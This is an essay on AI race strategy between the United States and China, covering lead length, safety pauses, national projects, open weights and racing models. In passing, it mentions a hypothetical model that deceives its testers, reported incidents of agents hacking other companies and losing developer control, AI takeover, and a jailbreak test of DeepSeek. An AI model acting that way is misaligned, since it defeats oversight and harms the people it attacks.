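Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for followers catching up. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, several years earlier than American intelligence thought most likely. Spies helped the Soviet Union, as did knowing that a bomb was possible. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later. During its four-year monopoly, the United States neither destroyed the Soviet programme nor prevented the blockade of Berlin. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s,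 a supposed Soviet lead, proved imaginary when satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles.

The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks because, as Thiessen and Brose argue, bombs can't help design better bombs, as AI might help design better AI. A country that can already destroy its enemy also gains little from a larger arsenal, whereas extra AI capability might stay useful for much longer. Still, the nuclear record does show that secrets leak and that a government may decline to use an overwhelming advantage while it has one.

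Someone who believes a lead would be decisive can also reply that sufficiently capable AI would supply the missing factors. It could design robots and the factories that build them, find new sources of energy, plan supply lines and train staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead relies on a leap of this kind in what AI can do. If the leader's AI could cut the 24 months in the example to six, the rival's better factories would no longer be enough to offset the lead.

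That reply is coherent, but it depends on much stronger assumptions about AI than proponents of the argument usually state. Mines, power stations and chip factories take years to build, partly because of construction, permits and physical testing, and better designs can shorten these only so much. The reply is most convincing for cyberattacks, because a country could use a new ability the same day without building a factory. But defenders can also use AI to repair flaws, and an attack often stops working once the victim has seen it. Bauschard also asks why an AI powerful enough to make industry, geography and alliances irrelevant would still obey the government that built it.

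## Is advanced AI safer if the United States leads?

People who want the United States to lead in AI usually give two reasons together. The political reason is that democracies should set the rules for AI, because a dictatorship with the best models would use them to repress its own people and coerce other countries. The safety reason is that a developer well ahead of its rivals can stop to fix a dangerous system, while one in a close race can't. People often merge these reasons because both favor a longer lead, but they lead to different conclusions about delay. On the political argument, every month of delay is harmful, while on the safety argument, the lead is valuable because it allows delay, as with the "surgical pause".

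### The political argument

The fullest recent version of this argument is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers the paper discusses. The company expects AI to transform economies and armies by 2028, and argues that the political systems that build the most capable models first will shape the rules for everyone else.

Anthropic mainly fears automated repression. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, which has limited how repressive they could be. Powerful AI could do much of that work. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and China has exported such technology to other autocracies. Anthropic also fears military uses. China's armed forces already buy DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of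 unmanned vehicles, and if a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to attack American infrastructure with it.

Anthropic describes two possible versions of 2028. In the one it wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so an ability that first appears in an American model that year reaches China in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad. The second version looks a lot like the present, since Anthropic says in the same paper that the American lead is "at least several months". Anthropic is therefore mostly warning that today's gap will persist while the models become far more powerful.

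To lengthen the lead, Anthropic proposes three measures:

- **Chips.** The government would crack down on smuggling, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in foreign data centres. The law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House voted 369 to 22 in January to close that gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.
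- **Distillation.** Congress would make it clearly illegal for Chinese companies to distil American models, and American companies would share information about attempts.
- **Exports.** The government would promote American AI abroad.

A lead of 12 to 24 months is an ambitious target. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute, up from roughly nine times now. On Astral Codex Ten's rough scale, that would add only one or two months to the lead. Most of the increase in the lead would have to come from stopping distillation, or from AI research speeding up most where there are the most chips. The controls could still be worthwhile, because without them China might close the gap in compute.

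None of the three measures requires American companies to release their models sooner. Exports would suffer if foreign customers kept losing access without notice, as they did in June, but chip controls work equally well whether a model comes out in June or July. Anthropic also counts hasty releases among the dangers of a close race. A reader can accept the company's whole political argument and still support a month of testing before each release.

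### The safety argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a lead makes AI safer in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he predicts an "intelligence explosion", a very fast form of recursive self-improvement. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too," he writes.

During the intelligence explosion, developers would have to decide whether they could trust systems cleverer than themselves. Aschenbrenner thinks they might need to stop for six months partway through, or move much of their computing from making AI more capable to making it controllable. A country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to do this. In his view, a two-year lead would allow enough time, but a two-month lead would leave no margin and push both sides to rush.

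In his plan, the lead would also help the United States negotiate with China. He considers an early treaty unrealistic because either side could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. Once the United States was clearly going to win, however, it could offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs. Anthropic likewise expects talks with China to go best when the American lead is large.

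Aschenbrenner's argument is in tension with his claim that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently. A government that values its lead for this reason will hesitate to give up even one month of it to make AI safer.

### What a seven-month lead can buy

Suppose an American developer is seven months ahead of its best Chinese rival when it finds that its newest system deceives the people testing it. The company wants to use this system to build the next one, but its engineers first need three months to fix the fault.

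If the company stops for three months while its rival keeps going, its lead falls from seven months to four, but it has a system it can trust. If it doesn't stop, it keeps the seven-month lead but builds its next model with a system that deceives the company's staff. It then takes the same risk as a company that is one day ahead, so its lead has not improved safety.

The table shows how much of a longer or shorter lead would remain after the three-month stop and after a six-month stop like the one Aschenbrenner suggests.

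| Lead at the start | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 month behind | 4 months behind |
| 7 months | 4 months ahead | 1 month ahead |
| 12 months | 9 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| 24 months | 21 months ahead | 18 months ahead |

A company seven months ahead could pause once for six months and still be ahead. If each new generation of models needed a three-month pause for repairs, the company would lose its lead during the third pause.

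The company could also slow down instead of stopping. If it worked at 70 percent of its usual speed for ten months, it would lose the same three months of progress. A pre-release review that lets research continue reduces the company's lasting lead by far less, probably a few days.

The main safety reason for wanting a lead is that it gives developers time to fix problems, and a rule against all delay would prevent them from using that time. Supporters of such a rule can still make the political argument, or hope that a large lead will persuade China to accept safety rules.

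Stopping doesn't solve the whole problem either. The Chinese company reaches the same stage four months after the American one resumes work, and its system may have the same fault. The world still gets the dangerous system unless the Chinese company also stops for three months, which would return the American lead to seven months.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of research notes by two AI safety researchers, lists four things a leader could do about this: give its fix to everyone, outpace all its competitors, persuade governments to restrict them, or sabotage them. Giving the fix away is the least hostile choice, but rivals in a hurry will use it only if adopting it takes little time or money.

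The company also doesn't know exactly how long its lead is. For Kimi K3, one calculation from Epoch AI's scores gave a range of 3.0 to 6.7 months. A company that wanted to be confident of staying ahead could have delayed its release by at most three months, the bottom of that range. If it believed the shortest estimates of 2026, a little over a month, it wouldn't have had time for the repairs.

### Saving the lead for the dangerous stage

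Defenders can reply that they oppose delay now, while models are fairly harmless, so that the country can delay later without losing its lead. This answers the charge of contradiction, because a month of lead used up by delaying today's models is no longer available for delaying a much more dangerous one.

The roadmap notes support this reply. They assume a responsible company with a lead of between one month and a year, and recommend that it normally pause when its AI systems are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. By then, AI can do much of the safety work, and people can study powerful systems directly instead of guessing from weak ones. If AI made safety research three times as fast, a three-month pause would produce nine months of work at today's speed. The notes recommend using most of the lead for this pause but not all of it, because the AI systems that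 take over the work will also need some time.

Amodei (2026) similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about today's dangers. He compares learning from those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

According to the roadmap notes, though, a company should consider stopping sooner if it might lose control of its systems before they reach the planned stage, or if its lead is long enough for both an early stop and a late one. It should also consider this if Chinese progress depends mainly on leaked American models and methods, because slowing down early would then sacrifice almost nothing. The researchers think that even if a company followed the plan, the most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by AI with goals of its own. They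 also expect real companies to carry on past the point where they should stop.

A company might carry on too long because it is hard to recognise when to slow down. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". By September he had decided that companies must slow down, because progress had accelerated over the summer and OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies. Few people know more about frontier models than Amodei, who heads Anthropic, yet he took eight months to change his position, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead.

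Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, opposed the plan and sided with President Trump, who was stressing the importance of winning. People who oppose delay can keep saying that the dangerous stage lies ahead until it has already passed. To be convincing, they would need to say in advance what would persuade them to stop, perhaps a model that deceives its testers or one that does most of a company's research without supervision.

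Developers and governments would have to test models to notice either sign. Opposing pre-release testing to protect the lead therefore makes it harder to know when to use that lead to delay a release. Short delays are also useful practice, since they show whether a company can stop when it promises to and how long repairs take.

### Would a Chinese lead be much worse?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised Anthropic's political argument in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He first disputes Anthropic's claim that a government can put a new AI ability onto the battlefield "in weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies with many uses, such as electricity, and found that they spread far more slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather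 than dramatic new weapons.

Ding also doubts that China would be better than the United States at putting equally good models to use. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. But the Stimson Center thinks China may be years ahead in using AI in factories and ports. Both could be right, since a country can automate its ports while its small firms avoid the cloud. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, a gap of a few months in 2028 will matter little, whichever country is ahead.

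One reader replied that Ding had largely dismissed the possibility of very rapid improvement. That criticism is fair, because a sufficiently capable AI, unlike electricity, might speed its own adoption by reorganising a company by itself. Ding's evidence on this point is suggestive but limited. Three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand spent their Fridays, for a time, cleaning up the AI's poor work.

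Ding's other main objection is that China would be unlikely to spread dictatorship merely by keeping pace in AI, though he takes AI surveillance seriously. He compares the idea to the old belief that the internet would make China and Russia democratic. Anthropic can answer that repression inside China is bad enough, but China doesn't need the world's best model to watch its own citizens, and on Anthropic's own figures an American lead would delay each new tool by only 12 to 24 months.

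The American lead wouldn't remove the threat to other countries either. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) described the worldwide spread of frontier Chinese systems as a growing threat to American security, however far ahead American companies are. If that is right, the United States needs defences against Chinese models as well as a lead over them.

In *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an Australian writer argues that, in the very long term, a Chinese Communist Party with total control might become less repressive because it would no longer fear revolt, and that AI could help planners avoid economic disasters like the Great Leap Forward. The writer concedes that entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed, but still expects most people to live fairly well.

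The writer still prefers an American lead, mainly because liberal societies have been better at improving their moral ideas, for instance by extending rights to women and minorities. The writer attributes mainland China's weaker record on pluralism to its government rather than its culture, because Taiwan shares that cultural heritage and does much better. One commenter on the post disagreed, saying they might slightly prefer a Chinese-led future and warning that Western government may not survive the arrival of human-level AI, wherever it first appears.

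Aschenbrenner probably gives the best defence of the political argument, and it doesn't depend on American values being better. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a system that can discover and correct its mistakes. No past dictatorship was permanent, partly because soldiers could join a coup and ordinary people could rebel. A ruler with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would be safe from both, so a mistake about who should rule could last forever.

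That is a strong reason to fear a dictatorship with superintelligence, even one that treated most people well. But an American president could use obedient machines in the same way. The argument for an American lead works only if courts, elections and a divided government continue to restrain whoever controls American AI, so it supports legal limits on that control as much as it supports a lead.

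### Does the builder matter if nobody can control the AI?

Bauschard doubts that a very powerful AI would obey its government. That doubt applies to Amodei's argument, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats it as an obedient weapon when he writes about China. An AI that ignored its developers would be no safer for Americans if those developers were American rather than Chinese.

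Defenders answer that some developers are more likely than others to lose control of their systems. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies are working to prevent. As evidence, Anthropic's paper notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

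CAISI's misuse figure shows that criminals could get help from DeepSeek's model more easily, but it is little evidence of whether the model would escape its developer's control. The first figure is more relevant to that question, though a company may run tests without publishing them. The most serious loss of control that became public in 2026 happened at OpenAI. That doesn't prove that American companies are less careful, because such failures should appear first in the most capable models, and a Chinese company might have kept a similar incident secret. The evidence shows that American developers are more open about safety, but it is much weaker on whether they are better at keeping control of their models.

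China's leaders also have a selfish reason for caution, since their party tolerates no rivals and would be unlikely to want an AI it couldn't control. But officials who fear punishment may hide bad news from the leaders.

Which country builds advanced AI first could matter a great deal even if the critics are right that the risk of losing control is the same everywhere. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that risk is 20 percent. If people do keep control, suppose the chance that a government uses AI for lasting repression is 10 percent when the United States gets there first and 50 percent when China does. The total chance of a terrible outcome is then 28 percent with the United States first and 60 percent with China first.

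If hurrying raises the chance that the United States gets there first from 80 to 85 percent, the overall chance of a terrible outcome falls from 34.4 to 32.8 percent. That benefit disappears if hurrying also raises the American risk of losing control from 20 to about 22 percent. The break-even point is only slightly higher, just under 23 percent, if Chinese developers are twice as likely as American ones to lose control. Hurrying looks better when it makes a bigger difference to who wins. If it raised the American chance of getting there first from 60 to 80 percent, and the risk of losing control again started out equal in both countries, hurrying would be worthwhile until the American risk reached about 29 percent.

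A one-month review that lets research continue should affect who gets there first much less than that. Suppose, using the first set of figures, that it lowered the American chance of getting there first from 80 to 79.5 percent. The review would be worth doing if it also reduced the American risk of losing control from 20 percent to below about 19.8 percent.

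## Should development be concentrated so that advanced AI can be delivered widely?

Some advocates of a longer American lead want to gather the country's chips and researchers into fewer hands. In their view, a concentrated effort would reach advanced AI sooner and could then share it with everyone. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Training a frontier model takes chips, electricity, talent and security on a scale that few organisations can afford.
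2. Competing companies waste some of these resources, because each repeats experiments that the others have already run in secret.
3. Pooling the resources ends the waste and lengthens the lead over China.
4. Running extra copies of a finished system costs little compared with building it, so its owner can offer it to the whole world.

Pooling compute could extend the lead substantially. By Astral Codex Ten's rough estimate, ten times as much compute adds one to two years of lead. If three companies with equal compute merged, the new organisation would have three times as much as each had before, which would add about six to 11 months. By most estimates, the whole American lead in 2026 was no longer than that.

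But a merger produces this gain only once, and a slower organisation would use it up. If the merged project worked at 90 percent of the companies' old speed while China kept its pace, it would lose 1.2 months of its lead a year, and a six-month gain would last five years. At 70 percent, the gain would be gone in 20 months. The project might reach its goal sooner if it used the chips that now serve the companies' customers for research, but it would have less capacity to serve those customers in the meantime.

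### Companies, partnerships and a national project

Today, a few private American companies train frontier models at their own expense and compete for customers. In a public-private partnership, the companies would stay separate, but the government would help pay for data centres, electricity or security and get early access or some control in return. In a single national project, the government would merge the companies' frontier work or take it over, and nobody else in the country would train frontier models.

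The best-known official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress. The top recommendation of the 32 it published in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the programme was meant to surpass anything China had created.

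The name "Manhattan Project" suggests more centralisation than the plan contained. A commenter on the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* pointed to the contracting terms, which would give the government broad multi-year authority to fund AI companies. The Pentagon would also make the work a national priority. This arrangement is closer to a partnership than to a state laboratory. Neither measure covers how the public would get the result. The comparison is awkward here because the Manhattan Project built atomic bombs in secret for a single customer.

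### What a single project would change

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, compares one merged project with several competing ones in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The group finds it very unclear which would be better, but tentatively guesses that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would give too few people too much power.

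A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside a large project can race each other too, and governments can regulate competing companies without merging them. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on the lead over China is just as uncertain. Pooled compute would speed up American research, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down, and China might respond with a merger of its own. Forethought also points out that if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, its leaders would find it politically harder to stop at the dangerous moment, even with a longer lead.

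Merging American developers into a single project would also change the effects of safety pauses. When OpenAI paused in 2026, Anthropic kept working. With only one project, every pause would be nationwide and would set the country back more. But the project's managers could pause more easily, because they wouldn't lose customers to another American company.

Concentrating development in one project could make advanced AI either easier or harder to protect from theft. The project could use the government's best defences and would have fewer separate systems to secure. But it would also be a more valuable target, and a big enough project might have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit than the companies it replaced.

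### The human cost of waiting

Apart from any concern about China, people want advanced AI soon because delay postpones the medicines, discoveries and economic growth it might bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning about extreme risks from AI, states this argument formally in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

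His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If it works, everyone keeps the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If it fails, it kills everyone immediately. With x as the chance of failure, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

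which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. The answer depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

A more useful model asks when to launch, since safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. The best time to wait, in years, is

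t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Suppose the risk today is 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. The formula then gives a wait of about eight months. At first, waiting reduces the risk by 2.1 percentage points a year. Over the same year 2.5 percent of people would die, but launching now would have a 20 percent chance of killing them anyway, and the survivors get a year of ordinary life. After these corrections, the loss from waiting is equivalent to 1.9 points a year, slightly less than the gain. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and it equals the loss when the risk reaches 18.6 percent.

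The result depends heavily on what people are assumed to value. The table shows how it changes in this example as Bostrom adds these assumptions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

| Assumption added | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None: every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months |
| People value each future year 3 percent less than the one before | 2.6 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | None |
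| Extra years are worth less to someone who already has many | 1.1 years |

Bostrom also considers how safety research might speed up once a finished system exists, because researchers could study it and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months and 25 percent a year for the next year. The best choice is then often to pause for those first 3.6 months, or until the end of the slower year. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For many of its assumptions, the paper supports a final pause several times longer than a 30-day government review, though people may cite it as a case for speed.

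### Objections to Bostrom's model

The model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. The model uses 2.5 percent because it assumes that a child and a 90-year-old have the same yearly chance of death. This assumption makes little difference to the average over decades, but it more than triples the number of deaths over the next few months. With the real figure, the best wait in the example would be years instead of months.

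In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticises the paper on moral grounds. It counts only people alive today and leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. Its model also counts years of life and their quality, but few of the other things people want. Haggstrom doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. The paper also doesn't mention consent, and Haggstrom thinks nobody should take such a gamble for humanity unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

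A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* added that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from one moral view, which he doesn't consider the whole truth. He also said that advising on an operation is different from deciding to have it, which is up to the patient. That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it doesn't help a company or government that wants to use the 97 percent figure to justify hurrying, because nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk whether they accept it.

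Bostrom accepts that waiting 50 years for superintelligence might make sense if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing by 90 percent. He gives no probability for such a breakthrough, so readers can't tell how much his case for a short wait depends on its being unlikely.

The argument is much weaker for the models of 2026 than for superintelligence. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach patients around the world. Customers who wait a month for a new model lose only its improvement over the old one, which may matter to a scientist or a small business but usually won't save a life.

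On Bostrom's assumptions, a pause that postponed superintelligence by a month would lead to five million deaths, the number of people who die in 30 days. A review that slowed research by only a tenth of a month would postpone superintelligence by three days, in which about 500,000 people die. That is a terrible number, but a catastrophe in Bostrom's model would kill everyone on Earth. With a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the review would be worthwhile if it lowered that risk by about 0.005 of a percentage point.

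The case for hurrying depends on wide delivery, because all these calculations assume that everyone gets the treatment. If the owners of superintelligence gave it to only one person in ten, and the others still had 40 years to live, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. The highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97 to 77 percent. If only one person in a hundred got the treatment, 99 of every 100 people would have risked their lives for no benefit, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 25 percent.

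### Who would control access?

Forethought expects a single project to give the public less access to advanced AI, because it wouldn't face the competition that forces companies to offer better products to more people at lower prices. Partial remedies include licensing the project's models to many companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them, and barring the project by law from lobbying or investing in the media. But a future government could repeal these rules, and Forethought asks what would make the project obey them once it was enormously powerful.

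In June 2026, the US government could restrict access to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 at short notice, even though several private companies were developing frontier models. If the government owned the only frontier project, it would always have this power over every frontier model, and only people the administration in power was willing to serve would get access.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme outcome. If AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI might in practice become the world's government without anyone planning it. The paper also says that bottlenecks might slow progress and let competitors catch up soon. The project would then be an unusually powerful supplier of AI.

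The Institute for Progress (IFP) warned in August 2026 that power can also become concentrated without a merger, if a company's internal models move further ahead of the ones it sells. A company whose AI did most of its research could gain a large economic advantage, or an advantage in hacking or persuasion. IFP calls the danger speculative but plausible.

There is already a small gap between the models a developer's staff can use and those available to the public. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got a model with about the same score. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 129 days, so a 105-day head start means access to a model that can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. If task length doubled every month, the same head start would mean tasks 11 times as long. The company's advantage over the public would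 become much larger even if it held its models back no longer than before.

A 30-day review adds a month to this gap, a drawback of delaying releases that would exist even if China had no AI industry. The review also gives officials early access, so the company and the government share the advantage until the public gets access.

Slower research could spread AI more widely. Under IFP's version of pacing, experts would define which kinds of automated research were too dangerous. A company that reached those limits would get incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, building new applications or making AI safer. Suppose it used 60 percent of its chips for research and 40 percent for customers. If it moved a third of the research chips to customers, it could handle 50 percent more customer use. Its customers would get the next model later but could use the current one more. But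 IFP thinks governments should not slow research lightly, because more capable AI could help cure diseases.

Outsiders also need a way to check the people in charge. Amodei's plan for pacing would put independent evaluators inside each frontier company, much as government supervisors work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervision works because the law requires it and banks risk heavy fines. Evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the engineers around them would soon apply for jobs at the company, and if its funders paid them well, they would not be independent. A national project would make the problem harder, since the government would have to supervise itself.

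### Giving the weights away

Publishing a model's weights is a more reliable way to deliver AI widely than trusting its owner to provide access. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model, adapt it and keep using it, whatever the developer or its government later decides. Cloud companies can compete to run the same model, which keeps the price close to the cost of the chips.

Chinese companies release their models' weights far more than American ones do. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that American companies keep even their older models closed, while Chinese companies apparently share their best. Openness brings Chinese companies attention, investors and recruits. It also helps them cope with the shortage of chips. They struggle to serve many users while training the next model, and people who download the weights can run the model on their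 own computers.

Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) argue in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* that China also releases cheap open models to gain prestige and influence, and to undermine the revenue that American companies need to pay for frontier research. They attribute the low cost of training these models partly to efficient designs and partly to distillation. To the extent that distillation matters, open models depend on someone else's expensive closed models and can't entirely replace them.

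*China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper Chinese open-weight models. According to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, the Chinese models offer about 90 percent of the capability at a fraction of the cost. But they aren't always cheaper, since Kimi K3 cost more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol when both were set to low effort. Buyers save more if they need only a small model or already own suitable computers.

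Open models also limit what closed developers can charge. In 2026 open models trailed closed ones by about four months on average, so customers who disliked an American company's terms could switch to a model that was only slightly worse. If the American lead grew to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, those customers would have a much worse alternative. A longer lead over China would also give the leading developers more power over their customers, including Americans.

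The disadvantage of open weights is that nobody can recall them. Fable 5 was taken offline and given a stricter filter, but Moonshot could not do the same with every copy of Kimi K3. Users who download a model can also retrain it to remove its refusals. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. That may be true of ordinary software faults, which outsiders can find and repair, but openness doesn't help if the model itself has a dangerous ability that its developer missed.

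Pre-release testing is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't correct mistakes once the weights are published. Yet the American review procedure of August 2026 exempted open models. As a compromise, a developer could offer a model as a closed service first and publish its weights some months later, after people had used it heavily and fixed the software flaws it could exploit. Users would still get a model that nobody could take away from them, though not the newest one.

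The supply of open Chinese models may not last either. In a speech the day after Moonshot announced K3, President Xi Jinping both encouraged open-source AI and called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). If Beijing decided that the most capable models were too dangerous to publish, the rest of the world would have to use weaker open models or accept whatever terms the closed developers offered.

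### Does leadership depend on the best model?

Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, may matter more than having the best model. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, divide the contest with China into five races. The United States may be narrowly ahead in developing AGI. It is in a weaker position in military adoption, economic adoption, and supplying the technology that other countries build on. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should avoid.

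A national project would help mainly with the first of these. Kahl and Mitre write that American security agencies lack early access to the latest models and buy technology slowly, while China leads the world in installing industrial robots. China offers poorer countries "good enough" AI and subsidised infrastructure, while American investors concentrate on rich markets. They quote David Sacks, who said that America would be winning if 80 percent of the world used its technology and losing if 80 percent used China's.

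In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Osaji (2026) describes a Chinese strategy of cheap, open and exportable models, supported by a five-year plan that centralises decisions about where to build data centres. Several companies still compete to build the models. This suggests that a country can pool some expensive resources without putting all its research into one project.

The US-China commission (USCC), which wanted a race to AGI in 2024, has moved towards this view. USCC's *Two Loops* (March 2026) describes open models as another path to AI leadership. Widespread use helps developers improve their models, and better models attract more users. People had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on Hugging Face. The commission also credits openness with helping Chinese companies stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips.

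Those 100,000 variants are better evidence of popularity than of power. A programmer can make a variant in an afternoon and never use it again. More importantly, someone who runs Qwen on their own computer pays Alibaba nothing and would keep the model if relations with China broke down, whereas a customer of a closed American service depends on its owner every day. Open models may therefore win more users while giving their developer's country less control over each of them. China would still gain if those users later bought its cloud services or chips, or adopted its technical standards.

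The case for diffusion also assumes that the best model is only moderately better than the rest. A model with 90 percent of the best model's capability is enough for most office work, but it may be useless for discovering a drug or breaking into a well-defended network. If the leader's AI began to improve very rapidly, the leader could use it to make cheaper models and win back customers. Kahl and Mitre expect the advantage of being first to shrink as frontier models become more accessible. It has shrunk so far, but it might stop shrinking if companies kept their best models to themselves.

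A month's delay has little effect on which country's AI other people adopt. If a hospital signs a five-year contract and every new model arrives a month late, it stays a month behind but still gets the improvements. When choosing a supplier, it will probably care more about the price, whether the system works in the local language, and whether a foreign government might switch it off. Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, accepts targeted controls on frontier abilities but warns that overly broad ones push developers abroad towards Chinese models and hardware. A fixed 30-day review that buyers can plan around is much less likely to do this than a sudden order like the one that took Fable 5 offline.

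## Does racing make accidents more likely?

Racing may make accidents more likely, because a company that fears being overtaken can save time by testing less. Its rival can then do the same, until both are taking risks that neither wanted. Serious AI accidents are still too rare to test this statistically, so researchers have mostly studied it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

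### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team can give up some speed to take precautions. The winner's AI then either works or causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. The model has five quantities:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
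- **µ** is the highest possible capability. If µ is large, skill matters much more than recklessness. If it is small, a careless team can easily beat a more skilful one.
- **s** is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- **e** is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

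A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by a gap Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind as long as

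(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

In equilibrium the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by being reckless and winning. The table shows two races, each between two teams, with enmity at 0.8 and the leader's capability at 0.9.

| Second team's capability | Gap | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
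|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

If the leader in the close race kept its safety at 0.75, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.65. That would be worth 0.65 to the second team, compared with 0.15 for staying behind.

This result supports the worry about losing a lead. If the gap of 0.6 represents seven months, losing one month would raise the chance of disaster from 25 to 36 percent. Losing three days, roughly the delay from a review that lets research continue, would raise it to 26 percent. But as with the "surgical pause", the lead makes the race safer only because the leader gives it up, in this case to take precautions.

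### Number of teams, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk before anyone knows how capable each team will be. The table uses their formulas with µ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
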